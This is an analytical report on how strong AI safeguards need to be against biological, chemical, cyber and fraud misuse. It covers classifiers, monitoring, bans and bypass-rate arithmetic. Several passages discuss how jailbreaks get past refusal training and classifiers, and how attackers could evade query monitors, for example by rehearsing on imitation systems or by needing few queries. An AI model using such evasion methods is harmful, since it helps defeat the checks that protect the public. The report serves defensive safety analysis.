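# How strong AI safeguards need to be against biological, chemical, cyber and fraud misuse

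## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the four kinds of misuse

Companies that offer general-purpose AI models try to prevent misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. A safeguard is any measure that prevents misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, using filters, banning accounts or limiting who gets access. The main concerns include biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

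Every safeguard sometimes fails, and a failure rate that is tolerable in one domain may be intolerable in another. A filter that stops nine in ten scam requests is plainly worth having, because scammers lose most of the model's help, even though the tenth request costs a victim some money. A filter that stops nine in ten bioweapon requests could still miss the one from the only person able to start an epidemic, and stopping the other nine would then have done little good. Whether a filter is good enough depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often they can try again, how much an answer helps them and how much damage a single success can do.

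### The layers around a hosted model

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can place controls before, inside and after the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it without the controls before and after it, and can retrain it to weaken those inside.

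Refusal training is the innermost layer. Developers train the model on examples of dangerous requests paired with the refusals they want, then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can therefore draw out knowledge the model would otherwise refuse to share. Removing that knowledge would be harder to bypass. Developers can filter dangerous material from the training data or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it, but vaccine research draws on much of the same biology as weapons research, and modest effort can sometimes reverse unlearning.

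The next layer is the classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains its classifiers on examples generated from written rules. In one example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the newer version of the system, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by monitoring the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which checks the question and answer together. The conversation can continue after a block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged requests about cybersecurity,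 biology and chemistry.

With a classifier in place, a jailbreak has to get the answer from the model and keep the classifier from flagging it. This often makes the answer worse. Some of the jailbreaks Anthropic studied cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered the score less, so jailbreaking does not reliably make a model perform poorly.

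Classifiers also block harmless requests, such as a student's question about how a vaccine weakens a virus. These errors, called false positives, are hard to avoid because so much of the subject matter is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For instance, a scan that finds a flaw in a company's software helps both the engineer who will fix the flaw and the intruder who would exploit it.

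Developers choose where to draw the line. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, including some harmless ones. By August, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on the GPT-6 Astra model would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

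Because serious misuse is rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Anthropic found that its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If one request in 100,000 were a genuine weapons request (an invented figure), a classifier with that error rate would block about fifty harmless requests for each harmful one, even if it caught every weapons request.

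Developers can monitor for misuse after the fact by reviewing stored records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable class of models, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. A jailbreak that defeats both the model's training and the classifier still leaves a record that the developer can use to train a better classifier, but by then the user has the answer. Monitoring is therefore more useful against an attacker who needs many answers over days or weeks than against one who needs a single answer. It can also flag legitimate researchers, because their pattern of questions can resemble an attacker's.

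Detecting jailbreak attempts lets a developer ban the user, which prevents further attempts. People who circumvent OpenAI's safeguards may lose access under its *Usage policies* (2026). If a filter misses one request in ten, a person who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the developer bans that person after three attempts, the chance is about 27%. Real attempts are not independent, and people who learn from each failure will do better. A developer can't ban someone for a jailbreak it doesn't detect, and a banned user may return under another name. The Frontier Model Forum lists stolen identities among the ways around identity checks.

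The last layer, restricted access, limits who can use the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. A jailbreak does not get an outsider through verification, so an attacker who relies on one is limited to Fable. Verification can still fail through false credentials or a dishonest employee at an approved organisation, and the attacker then faces fewer safeguards.

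### What a jailbreak unlocks, and how often

Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Many unlock only material within the safety margin, which was probably harmless anyway. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing one type of attack code. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful requests in a domain, so a single technique would get answers to almost any question about making a biological weapon. Breadth matters most when the harm takes several steps, because a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them, as Anthropic notes in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks.

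The bypass rate, written *b*, is the share of misuse attempts that get past all the safeguards. If 1,000 people ask for help with a phishing campaign and 20 of them get it, *b* is 0.02. With several layers of safeguards, *b* is the product of the layers' bypass rates, provided that each layer's rate counts only the attempts that reached it. In Anthropic's tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with safety training and no classifiers, and adding the first generation of classifiers reduced that to 4.4%. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% of the attempts that had got past the training (0.86 × 0.051 ≈ 0.044).

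That gain depends on the two layers failing on different attempts. If one trick beats both, the second layer adds nothing, which is why the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards with "uncorrelated failure modes". A measured success rate also depends on who made the attempts and which prompts they used. The 4.4% comes from people trying to break the system. Careless amateurs would probably succeed less often, and a patient expert might succeed more often.

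Bypassing a safeguard matters only to the extent that the model's answer helps the attacker. Uplift is how much a model increases someone's chance of causing harm, compared with the tools they already have. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw before any other tool would have given an attacker a lot of uplift, but the same output gives none today because every scanner detects the flaw. Uplift can therefore shrink as other tools improve, even if the model stays the same.

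Downstream defences act after the model has answered and are outside the developer's control. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check each order against a database of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match.

No developer claims complete resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any AI model and aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and resources that they can be caught before anyone uses them at scale. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's survey for policymakers, finds that none of the available methods is wholly reliable. How much failure is tolerable depends on the domain, because the domains differ in who attempts the misuse, what they want from a model and what must still happen outside the chat before anyone is harmed.

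### The four domains

The people who might seek a biological weapon range from lone individuals to terrorist groups and state programmes. Those with little training want a model to replace the teachers and colleagues they lack, while trained teams want help with difficult research. Anthropic's capability thresholds reflect a similar difference, with "CB-1" covering the making of known chemical and biological weapons and "CB-2" the making of novel ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1, but found this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Even with a model's help, someone still has to acquire biological material, work with it successfully in a laboratory, produce enough of it and release it. Screening DNA orders can interrupt that sequence, but the Frontier Model Forum reported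 in July 2025 that the law did not require screening and some suppliers did not do it.

Chemical weapons attract some of the same groups, and also individuals with a few particular victims in mind. They want to know which substance to make and how to make it from materials they can get. Developers often group chemical weapons with biological ones, as Anthropic did when it put both under one heading in Fable 5's classifiers. But a chemical agent does not reproduce or spread from victim to victim, so the amount the attacker makes and delivers limits the harm. Someone has to buy the starting materials, carry out a synthesis that may injure whoever does it, and get the product to the victims. Controls on the sale and export of chemicals and equipment are the main downstream defence.

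Cyberattackers include criminals who want money and state services that want secrets or sabotage. They want models to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and, with newer models, carry out whole stages of an intrusion. Defenders want much the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses, but these can also help attackers exploit those weaknesses and steal credentials. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* discusses this tension throughout. Cyberattacks require less work outside the chat than biological or chemical attacks, since the work takes place on computers and an AI agent can do much of it. The attacker still needs a target with an unpatched weakness and enough time inside the system before someone notices. Defenses at this stage include patching, intrusion detection and backups, and Shah and colleagues propose using AI to patch critical infrastructure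 quickly.

Of the four kinds of misuse, fraud probably involves the most people. Scammers want large amounts of plausible text, such as messages in a victim's own language, invented identities, and patient replies to hundreds of targets at once. A single request often looks like ordinary correspondence, so a classifier has little evidence of fraud to detect. Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from Fable 5's cyber classifiers unless malware or another cyber element is present, but notes that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A scam takes money only if a victim believes the message and sends a payment, and a bank can still prevent the loss by holding a suspicious transfer, even after every safeguard on the model has failed.

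## First step: describe how the harm is distributed

Stopping nine in ten attempts prevents most of the harm from scams but perhaps little of the harm from biological weapons, because a single biological attack could cause nearly all of that harm. A developer deciding what bypass rate to tolerate therefore needs to know how the harm in each domain is distributed as well as how large it is.

A harm profile describes how harm is distributed using five properties. The first is the number of attempts, because each attempt gives a safeguard another chance to fail. Records usually count only completed attacks, so they understate this number. The second and third are the size of a typical event and the size of the largest plausible one, which may be far larger than anything on record. The fourth is whether the harm spreads by itself. A contagious pathogen or a self-copying computer program can keep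 reaching new victims after the attacker has stopped, so the damage no longer depends on the attacker's resources. The fifth is whether anyone can reverse the harm, which is impossible for a death, or compensate the victims, as a bank does when it refunds a stolen payment.

### Heavy tails and misleading averages

Harm is heavy-tailed when a few very large events account for most of the total. It is distributed when it consists of very many small losses, none of which dominates. The usual model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If *m* is the smallest event that counts, the probability that an event is at least as large as *x* is

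P(X ≥ x) = (m/x)^a

where *a* is the tail exponent. Each tenfold rise in size makes an event 10^a times rarer. With *a* = 3, an event ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, so very large events hardly matter. With *a* = 1, it is only ten times rarer, and a smaller exponent makes the tail heavier still.

The exponent also determines how much of the harm comes from the largest events. The top 1% of events are those above the size *x* where (m/x)^a = 0.01, and they cause a share of the total harm equal to 0.01^(1−1/a). That share is about 5% for *a* = 3 and about 66% for *a* = 1.1.

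The formula works only when *a* is greater than 1. At 1 or below, large events become rarer too slowly to offset their size, and the average is infinite. Real harm has a ceiling, since an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the real average is finite. But that average depends on how the distribution behaves close to the ceiling, where nobody has data.

This is why a past average is a poor predictor of future harm. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (Corral, 2024) explains that when *a* is below 1, the average keeps rising as the record gets longer. With *a* = 0.7, doubling the number of events multiplies the total harm by about 2.7, so the average rises by about a third. When *a* is between 1 and 2, the true average is finite, but estimates of it vary greatly. A short record will usually miss the rare events that cause most of the harm, which makes its average too low.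 If it happens to include one, its average may be much too high.

### Epidemics

Natural epidemics provide the longest record of harm that spreads by itself. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu caused almost three-quarters of the deaths. Without the Black Death, the average would be about 3 million.

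Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that models only the largest observations. They rescaled the death tolls so that the upper limit, world population, became infinite, fitted a Pareto-like tail to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, and converted the results back. They estimated the exponent *a* at about 0.62, with a range of roughly 0.47 to 0.91 for one standard error either way. The exponent stayed below 1 when they varied each death toll by up to 20% and when they removed up to seven epidemics at random. They calculated that an epidemic in this tail would kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

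The main criticism comes from *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), which finds that a log-normal distribution fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. A log-normal tail eventually thins faster than any Pareto tail. The estimated exponent also rises with the cut-off, from 0.34 for epidemics above about 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above about 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest cut-offs. A true Pareto tail would give roughly the same exponent each time. The record is also incomplete, with only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths that Corral lists. Removing known epidemics at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't correct for unknown ones.

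Corral's objection weakens the case for a Pareto tail, but epidemics are not much less dangerous if the tail is log-normal. Under the fitted log-normal, an epidemic that had already killed a million people would go on to kill about 109 million on average. Corral considers that figure exaggerated, but it shows how much risk is possible with a log-normal tail. Corral's later paper compares several assumptions about how the tail ends near the world's population. Depending on the assumption, the average death toll for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people ranges from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, and there isn't enough historical data to tell which assumption is right. Estimates of the harm from a future epidemic based on past ones are therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten.

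A larger dataset also gives an exponent below 1. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They measured intensity as deaths per year divided by world population, and found an exponent of about 0.71. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. As a result, even assuming the distribution of intensities never changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu has ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% since 1600.

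We should expect heavy tails from anything that spreads, because differences in growth rate compound. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, while one that doubles twice as fast grows about a millionfold in that time. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that growth rates can have a thin-tailed distribution while the resulting death tolls follow a Pareto distribution. Public health measures complicate this, because people respond as an outbreak grows.

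All of this evidence concerns natural disease. Engineered pathogens have no comparable record, so estimates depend on judgement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament that asked about a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave this a 0.85% chance of happening by 2100, and domain experts gave it 4%. Their estimates for human extinction from such a pathogen were 0.01% and 1% respectively, a hundredfold difference that past events can't resolve because nothing like this has happened.

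### Terrorist attacks

Records of terrorism show that the death tolls of deliberate attacks are heavy-tailed, though much less so than those of epidemics appear to be. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968 and fitted a Pareto tail to those with at least 12 deaths. The exponent was about 1.4 (reported as 2.38, because the paper's convention adds one). *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) got nearly the same result from 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. With this exponent, the largest 1% of attacks in the tail would cause about 27% of the tail's deaths.

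Clauset and Woodard also asked whether the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed about 2,750 people, was a freak event. The next largest attack in the data killed about 500. They removed the New York attack, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a tail distribution to each sample. The estimated chance of at least one attack as large as the New York attack over the forty years was 30–35% with a Pareto tail and 11% with a log-normal, so the choice of distribution changes the estimate about threefold. The 2007 study had rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard could not rule it out with the data.

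The number of attacks matters even more. In Clauset and Woodard's forecasts for 2012–2021, the chance of another attack of that size was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year and 64–94% with 10,000. If AI models led more people to attempt attacks, the chance of an extreme one would rise even if the typical attack were no deadlier. The data leave out foiled plots, so these estimates reflect the police work and security of the period.

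Too few chemical and biological attacks have been recorded to estimate the exponent reliably. Clauset and colleagues had data on only 19 that killed or injured anyone between 1968 and 2006. They estimated *a* at about 0.5, but the Tokyo sarin attack accounts for 96% of the recorded casualties, and they note that the database's casualty figure for that attack is too high. The other 18 attacks killed or injured an average of about 11 people each. The data combine chemical and biological weapons, so we can't use them to compare the two.

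*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (White, 2013) uses assassinations of American presidents to illustrate a further problem with forecasting rare human acts. In 1864, no president had ever been assassinated, so a forecast from history would have predicted no assassinations over the next forty years, but three presidents had been assassinated by 1901. A forecast made in 1902 from the previous forty years would have predicted five more during the twentieth century, but there was only one.

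### Cyber losses and data breaches

Cyber losses look about as heavy-tailed as epidemics. Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found an exponent of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1, for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. For financial losses, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 from work by Eling and co-authors. In the insurance data behind *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), the average loss from 719 malicious data breaches was about 47 times the median.

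The newest estimate covers both ordinary and catastrophic events. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) started with 24 events over 30 years that each cost at least $1 billion. They then used a language model to extract smaller events from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024, and estimated the cost of each from its number of victims. Every tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times less likely, which implies an exponent of about 0.7 to 0.85. They extrapolate that an event costing $100–250 billion would happen about once every 206 years. Even at $250 billion per event, the average is only about $1.2 billion a year, far below the loss in the year such an event happens.

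As with epidemics, the extreme end of the distribution is uncertain. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) finds that a log-normal and a Pareto distribution with a maximum size fit the sizes of large hacks equally well. There must be a maximum because a breach can't expose more records than exist. The same study finds that the largest breaches have been growing, so even a good fit to past breaches may understate the size of future ones.

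The tail is heavy partly because victims differ so much in size. Maillart and Sornette point out that a few organisations are enormous and that the largest possible breach grows faster than the size of the organisation. NetDiligence (2025), which studies insurance claims, found that large companies made up 2% of its dataset but more than half of the incident costs. A moderately skilled attacker can therefore cause an extreme loss by getting into a very large company.

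Most cybercrime is much smaller and far more frequent. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) counts an average of about 3,000 significant incidents each quarter. It puts the median loss at almost $3 million and extreme losses at $32 million. Cyentia's earlier *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) covers 103 of the largest losses from 2015 to 2019. Their median was $47 million, five exceeded $1 billion, and the NotPetya campaign alone accounted for nearly a fifth of the total.

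Henderson and colleagues found that small and catastrophic events fit the same distribution, so the data show no obvious size at which routine crime ends and systemic attacks begin. Separating them is still useful because routine attacks hit organisations one at a time, and insurance can spread the cost. A systemic attack hits many organisations at once, through shared software or self-spreading code, so insurers and repair teams face all the losses together. Requests for help attacking a single company's network may also look quite different from requests for help with a self-spreading attack, which gives developers some chance of setting different safeguard levels for each.

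### How fraud losses spread across victims

Fraud is far more common than any of these attacks. *Fraudemic* (2023), a report by the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, estimates that there were about 10,800 frauds per 100,000 UK adults in the year to March 2022. In a US Federal Reserve survey, 21% of adults said they had experienced financial fraud within the past year (*More than one in five Americans fell victim to financial fraud*, Banking Exchange).

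Most individual fraud losses are small. The UK government's *Scale and nature of fraud*, using 2017 survey data for England and Wales, puts 62% of losses under £250 and 5% at £2,500 or more. Losses of at least £2,500 are therefore about eight times rarer than losses of at least £250. This decline is roughly as slow as the one Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events, so fraud losses are very unequal too. However, two data points can't establish a Pareto tail, and the survey misses many of the largest losses.

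Fraud is distributed because the most any one victim can lose is small compared with the total. A person can lose only what they own or can borrow. In a city of a million adults, the Social Market Foundation's rate implies about 108,000 frauds a year. If the average loss were £200 (an invented figure), the total would be about £22 million, and a single loss of £200,000 would be less than 1% of it. Across a whole country, the share would be negligible.

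Fraud against businesses is more concentrated. In business-email compromise, criminals use email to trick companies into sending money. *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise* notes that these scams take far more from each victim than ordinary phishing does. Losses are probably also more concentrated by offender than by victim, because one gang can defraud thousands of people. A single bypass of AI safeguards may therefore help a gang with its whole campaign.

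Victims can often get their money back. In the UK survey, about three-quarters of incidents with a loss ended in a full refund. The rate was 86% for bank and credit account fraud but only 42% for consumer and retail fraud. US consumers are generally not liable for fraudulent card charges, but in the Federal Reserve survey, 63% of victims of other kinds of fraud lost money. Although refunds move the cost to banks and shops and don't relieve the distress, they prevent many losses from ruining the victim.

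### What frequent and rare failures can teach

The more often harm occurs, the sooner a developer can also learn that a safeguard is failing. Suppose that scammers try to misuse a model 1,000 times a day and the bypass rate rises from 2% to 4%. Successful attempts would go from about 20 a day to about 40, and anyone counting them would notice within days. The developer could then fix the safeguard, and banks could refund some of the money that victims had lost in the meantime.

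Suppose a safeguard keeps the risk of a catastrophic attack at one per century. The probability of ten years without an attack would be about 90%. If the safeguard were failing and the true risk were one per decade, that probability would still be about 37%, so a decade without an attack would be only weak evidence about a tenfold difference in risk. It could also mean that nobody had tried, or that everyone who tried had failed in the laboratory. The first clear evidence that the safeguard was failing might therefore be a catastrophic attack.

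Developers can learn from frequent harm only if they find out about it. A fraud victim usually reports the loss to a bank or the police, and may not know that a model wrote the message. The developer then needs reports from those organisations, or its own monitoring, to connect the fraud to a failing safeguard. Routine cybercrime has a similar problem, because companies may discover an intrusion late or keep it quiet. But the information does exist in both domains, so a developer can start with an imperfect safeguard against fraud and improve it, whereas a safeguard against biological weapons has to be strong enough before anyone has seen it fail in real use.

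### The four profiles

The table gives a profile for each domain, with cyber in two rows. Each cell ends with "data" if it rests mainly on recorded events and "judgement" if it rests mainly on reasoning, forecasts or extrapolation. The counts cover only recorded events, because nobody has a reliable count of attempts.

| Domain | Number of events | Typical event | Largest plausible event | Spreads by itself? | Reversible or compensable? |
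|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Very few: 19 attacks with casualties in 1968–2006, including chemical ones (data) | About 11 killed or injured, leaving out the largest attack and including chemical ones (data) | Tens of millions of deaths or more (judgement) | Yes, if the agent is contagious (data from natural epidemics) | No, deaths are permanent, though treatment and vaccines may limit them (judgement) |
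| Chemical weapons | Very few: included in the same 19 attacks (data) | Included in the same average of about 11 (data) | Perhaps thousands of casualties, limited by the amount released (judgement) | No (judgement) | No for deaths and lasting injuries (judgement) |
| Cyber: routine crime | About 3,000 significant incidents a quarter (data) | Median loss of almost $3 million (data) | Tens of millions of dollars (data) | Usually not (judgement) | Often, through backups and insurance (judgement) |
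| Cyber: rare systemic attacks | 24 events of at least $1 billion in 30 years (data) | Billions of dollars (judgement) | $100–250 billion (judgement, extrapolated from data) | Sometimes, through self-copying code (judgement) | Partly, but many victims need help at once (judgement) |
| Fraud and scams | About 10,800 per 100,000 UK adults a year (data) | Under £250 (data) | A person's savings or a large company payment (judgement) | No (judgement) | Often: about three-quarters of incidents with a loss ended in a full refund in England and Wales (data) |

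## Second step: turn the harm into a required level of robustness

To turn a harm profile into a target for a safeguard, a developer starts by multiplying four numbers:

expected yearly harm = N × b × s × D

*N* is the number of misuse attempts in a year. An attempt is a whole project, such as one group's effort to build a weapon or one scam against one victim, however many questions it involves. *b* is the bypass rate. *s* is the uplift, or how much the model raises the chance of success for an attempt that has got past the safeguards. If a group had a 2% chance of success with other tools and 3% with the model, *s* would be 1 percentage point. *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt.

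The developer then needs a tolerance, *T*, which is the most expected harm per year that it will accept. The harm stays within the tolerance as long as

b ≤ T / (N × s × D)

The right-hand side is the required robustness. The table shows it for two kinds of misuse, with a tolerance of $100 million a year. All the inputs are invented.

| | Pandemic attack | Scams |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 10 | 10 million |
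| Success added by the model (s) | 1% | 1% |
| Damage per success (D) | $10 trillion | $5,000 |
| Expected yearly harm with no safeguards | $1 trillion | $500 million |
| Highest tolerable bypass rate (b) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |

The $10 trillion could stand for a million deaths valued at $10 million each. Putting a price on deaths is a value judgement, but all harm has to be in the same unit for the formula to work.

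A pandemic does two billion times as much damage as a scam but is attempted a million times less often, so the required bypass rate is 2,000 times lower. A safeguard that let through one attempt in five would be good enough for scams, but would leave an expected $200 billion a year of pandemic harm. Letting through only one scam in 10,000 would cut expected scam losses to $50,000 a year, far below the tolerance, but would probably also block a lot of ordinary correspondence.

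Expected harm is an average, and for pandemics the harm in any actual year is far from that average. With no safeguards, these inputs imply a pandemic about once every ten years and no pandemic harm in the years between.

### Which inputs drive the answer

Because the formula is a product, a tenfold change in any input changes the required bypass rate tenfold.

| Change | Pandemic attack | Scams |
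|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 |
| N, s or D ten times larger, or T ten times smaller | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
| N, s or D ten times smaller, or T ten times larger | 1 in 1,000 | No limit |
| N, s and D all ten times larger | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| N, s and D all ten times smaller | 1 in 10 | No limit |

"No limit" means the expected harm would stay within the tolerance even if every attempt got through. A developer might still want a safeguard, but this tolerance wouldn't require one.

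The same proportional error in any input has the same effect on the result, so the least certain inputs matter most. For scams, surveys give reasonable figures for the number of victims and the size of their losses, and the main unknown is how much a model adds. For a pandemic attack, all three inputs are uncertain. Nobody has a count of attempts, estimates of how much a model adds to the chance of success come from experiments that stop well short of a real weapon, and the average death toll is uncertain by about a factor of ten even with data from natural epidemics. The 1 in 10,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. But the pandemic limit would still be 1 in 10 if all three inputs were ten times too high, so the contrast with scams is more certain than either number.

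Uncertainty also makes the requirement stricter. Suppose that *s* for a pandemic attack is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, and expected harm depends on the average. Using the average lowers the highest tolerable bypass rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 37,000. A developer who uses a best guess for each input will tend to require too little robustness when the true value could be much higher than the guess.

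### Counting queries instead of attempts

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris described much the same contrast in Redwood Research's 2024 *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. They expected a bioweapon project to need at least hundreds of queries, because a small team without top experts would want the equivalent of many hours of advice. Cybercrime already employs thousands or tens of thousands of hackers, so a model does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper. Keeping the damage below $100 million might only require holding cybercrime queries below about 100,000.

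That works out to $1,000 of damage per query. A 500-query project with a 1% chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic would do an expected $200 million of damage per query. Greenblatt and Shlegeris don't derive the 100,000, so it is only a rough guide, but the gap between the two damage figures is so wide that the exact number hardly matters.

They also argued that a developer can take advantage of how many queries an attacker needs to make. Under their scheme, users must prove their identity before using a model with strong biology knowledge. Automated monitors score every query, human experts review the most suspicious 0.1%, and the developer bans anyone caught seeking a weapon and reports them to the FBI. This can work even if the monitors are quite poor. If a project takes 100 queries and each has only a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance of escaping detection is 0.95¹⁰⁰,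 or about 0.6%, so the developer catches about 99.4% of attackers before they finish.

The calculation is correct, but 0.6% is about sixty times the bypass rate allowed in the pandemic example. In theory, closing the gap looks surprisingly easy, because with a 9% chance of catching each query, only about one attacker in 12,500 would finish undetected.

Catching 99.4% of attackers would also not be enough if there were many of them. With 200 attackers, the chance that at least one finishes all 100 queries is 1 − 0.994²⁰⁰, or about 70%, though that person would still have to make the weapon work. Redwood Research anticipates this objection and proposes a rule that the developer must shut down access or make the monitoring much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into people who tried to build bioweapons with the developer's models. The rule would take effect at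 about the fourth attacker, when the chance that anyone had got through was only about 2%. It works best if attackers come one after another and the human reviewers are quick. If fifty people started in the same week, many could finish before the fourth investigation opened.

These figures assume that each query has an independent 5% chance of being caught. An average catch rate of 5% could also mean that the monitors catch 5% of attackers almost immediately and never catch the rest. Asking 100 questions would then be no riskier than asking one, and 95% of attackers would finish. Even if only one attacker in ten has a technique that reliably fools the monitors, the bypass rate can't fall below 10%, which is a thousand times the pandemic limit, however many queries the project takes.

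Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that the scheme fails against someone who consistently gets past both the model and its monitors. They hope that an attacker would have to experiment to find such a technique, and that the developer would ban the attacker first. To make the search harder, they suggest using several different monitors and hiding random parts of each exchange from some of them. But an attacker can experiment elsewhere, for instance on an imitation of the system built from open models, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris would let their own testers do the same. The emergency rule also depends on independence, because undetected attackers don't lead to investigations.

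The number of queries is another weak point, because an attacker who needed only a few very good answers would be much less likely to be caught. With the same 5% catch rate, the developer would catch about 79% of attackers who needed 30 queries and 40% of those who needed ten. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think so few queries probably wouldn't help much with bioterrorism, but they call this a possible crux.

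For cybercrime, they propose something closer to a running budget for damage, which a single pandemic would use up. Identity checks might not be practical on a developer's main service, so banned users could return. The developer would instead estimate how many cybercrime queries were being answered and how much damage the answers were causing, and add identity checks if the total damage reached a set level.

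### When one jailbreak works for everybody

The basic formula treats the bypass rate as a constant, as if each attempt had its own small chance of getting past the safeguards. But someone may find a universal jailbreak and share it. The bypass rate then rises from near 0 to near 1 for everyone who has it, and stays there until the developer fixes the problem.

Expected harm depends on the average bypass rate over the year. If a safeguard is perfect except while a shared jailbreak is working, and everyone uses the jailbreak, the average bypass rate equals the fraction of the year for which it works. The scam limit of 1 in 5 therefore allows 73 days a year, while the pandemic limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about 53 minutes. A single week-long jailbreak would raise the average to about 1.9%, or 190 times the pandemic limit.

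Repair time can therefore matter more than the usual bypass rate. A developer with a 1 in 100,000 bypass rate and slow repairs may be less safe than one with a 1 in 20,000 rate that can fix a jailbreak, or switch off the affected service, within minutes. Repair time also includes the period before the developer learns that a jailbreak works, which may be long.

However, 53 minutes is too strict if an attacker needs the model for months. Someone with a working jailbreak for a day can get a day's worth of help, and will then be stuck again at the next obstacle.

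In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) include this delay in their risk estimate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Here, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant's expected contribution to large-scale harm stays below a threshold. The paper considers only "novices", people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

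Their model of uplift starts from the same quantities as the basic formula. For any version of the assistant, the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage per success. *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. To find the uplift, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant available and subtracts the risk with no assistant. The uplift has to stay below the threshold.

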